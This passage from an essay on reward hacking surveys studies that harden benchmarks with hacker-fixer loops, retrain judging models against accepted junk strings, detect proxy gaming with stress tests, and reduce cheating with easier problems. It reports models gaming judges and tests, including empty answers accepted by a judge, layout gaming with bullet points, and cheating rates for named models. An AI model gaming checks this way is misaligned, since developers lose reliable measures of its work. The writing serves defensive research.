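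Developers can search for faults repeatedly by having one model cheat and another repair the faults it exploits. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) tested this on two programming benchmarks. On KernelBench, the success rate of known exploits that the repairs weren't designed for fell from 62% to 0%, and honest programs still passed as often. On Terminal Bench, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The repairs may have worked better on KernelBench because its tasks have more in common, so one repair can protect many of them.

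The model used to find faults doesn't have to be the strongest. On KernelBench, repairs based on attacks by Gemini 3 Flash reduced the attack success rates of two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, from 76% and 61% to zero. Repair can also be cheap. Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic process that repaired nine of eleven faulty coding tasks for $3.60.

Judging models are harder to repair because they have no readable list of rules. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched text that a judging model was likely to produce for short strings that it would accept in place of an answer. They then retrained it to reject those strings while still accepting correct answers.

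They tested the repair by training a small policy ten times with the original judging model and ten times with the repaired one. With the original, five runs on one set of mathematics problems and three on another collapsed, producing many wrong answers that the judge accepted. None of the runs with the repaired model collapsed in this way. On the first set, the average number of wrong answers accepted in a run fell from 655 to 42 out of 8,000. Most of the wrong answers the original model accepted were empty, and these almost disappeared even though the retraining had targeted other kinds of string. Two of the ten runs with the repaired model still drifted towards very short answers.

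Retraining still left some faults. A fresh search on a second judging model produced 3,954 new strings, which worked 31% of the time after ordinary retraining and 12% of the time when the retraining examples covered nine kinds of string equally. The variety of the examples mattered more than their number. Ten varied examples cut the success rate of unfamiliar strings to 4%, but fifty that came mostly from two kinds left it near 100%. With only five examples, the judging model became too strict and rejected 16.5% of correct answers. Li and colleagues did not test repeated rounds of training and repair, so we don't know whether a policy would run out of strings to exploit or keep adapting, as foil fencers did after the timing change.

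### Watching for the gap to open

A detector that worked well at the start may become less reliable as the model changes. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) compared scores from judging models with human ratings at ten checkpoints during training. For summaries scored by GPT-4, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61. An alarm based on this fall went off at the fourth checkpoint. It generally went off about three checkpoints before people noticed the decline in quality.

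The correlation can fall even when the model isn't exploiting its judge, because if nearly all the answers become good, the remaining differences are small and harder for anyone to rank. Akter and colleagues therefore added a second test, in which they changed an answer's layout while keeping its content, then changed its content while keeping the layout. In one genuine improvement, changing the layout lowered the score by 0.08 and changing the content lowered it by 0.15. In one exploit, where the judging model was rewarding bullet points and headings, changing the layout lowered the score by 0.31 and changing the content raised it by 0.12.

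The full system caught 78.6% of the cases that people had identified as exploitation, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the rest. Because most answers were honest, about one flag in four was a false alarm. When the layout changes accidentally altered the meaning, the share of non-exploiting cases wrongly flagged rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. Checking doubtful cases by hand took about 25 minutes per training run, in addition to the human ratings needed to track the correlation.

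The models in this study adapted to the judging model but did not have to adapt to the alarm. When Akter and colleagues attacked the system with full knowledge of how it worked, the share of correct flags fell to 65.9%. Using the alarm to trigger a correction improved the models' results with human raters by 8.3 points. But if the alarm triggers a penalty for bullet points, the model may learn to avoid them and use long sentences or confident phrasing instead.

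### Making honest work easier

Some models cheat less when honest work is easier. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* included harder versions of its tasks, which left the same opportunities to cheat but raised the median length of an honest solution from 12 steps to 23. Cheating did not fall for any of the 13 models, and for o3 it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated on 1.8% of the harder ones, though that difference alone could be chance.

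The same effect appears during training. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems the policy had to solve. The policy exploited the judging model in seven of the runs with hard problems and none of those with easy ones. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only one of eight answers that earns a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. Each accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.9 when the judging model accepts about one answer in five, compared with only about 0.7 when it accepts two in three.

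Developers could therefore start with problems that a model can often solve, then move to harder ones as it improves. This adds no penalties, so it creates no false alarms, but the model learns less from easy problems and the blind spot remains. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### When should people judge?

Human judgement is most valuable when an agent can follow the measured rule while defeating its purpose in a way nobody predicted. It works best when there are few cases and the official has enough time and evidence to judge them. A person may need to decide whether a brief holding offence at a corner kick mattered, but there is little reason to rely on a person's estimate of where a tennis ball landed when cameras can measure it.

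Going back to human judges can also bring back their old faults, as happened when boxing returned to scoring whole rounds and favouritism became easier again. A challenge system like baseball's is a compromise that keeps some of the umpire's blind spots.

For language models, having people assign every reward again would often make matters worse. The hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment could not have served as a trusted check. Even at their pace of three minutes per answer, people would need 640 hours to mark the 12,800 answers in the lighter of Egashira and colleagues' two schedules, and careful marking would take far longer.

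A person can do more when they review a small sample with no time limit and look for conduct that the detector's designers did not expect. Meta's researchers found the fault in Gaia2's early verifier this way, and they added a check that could run on every later answer.
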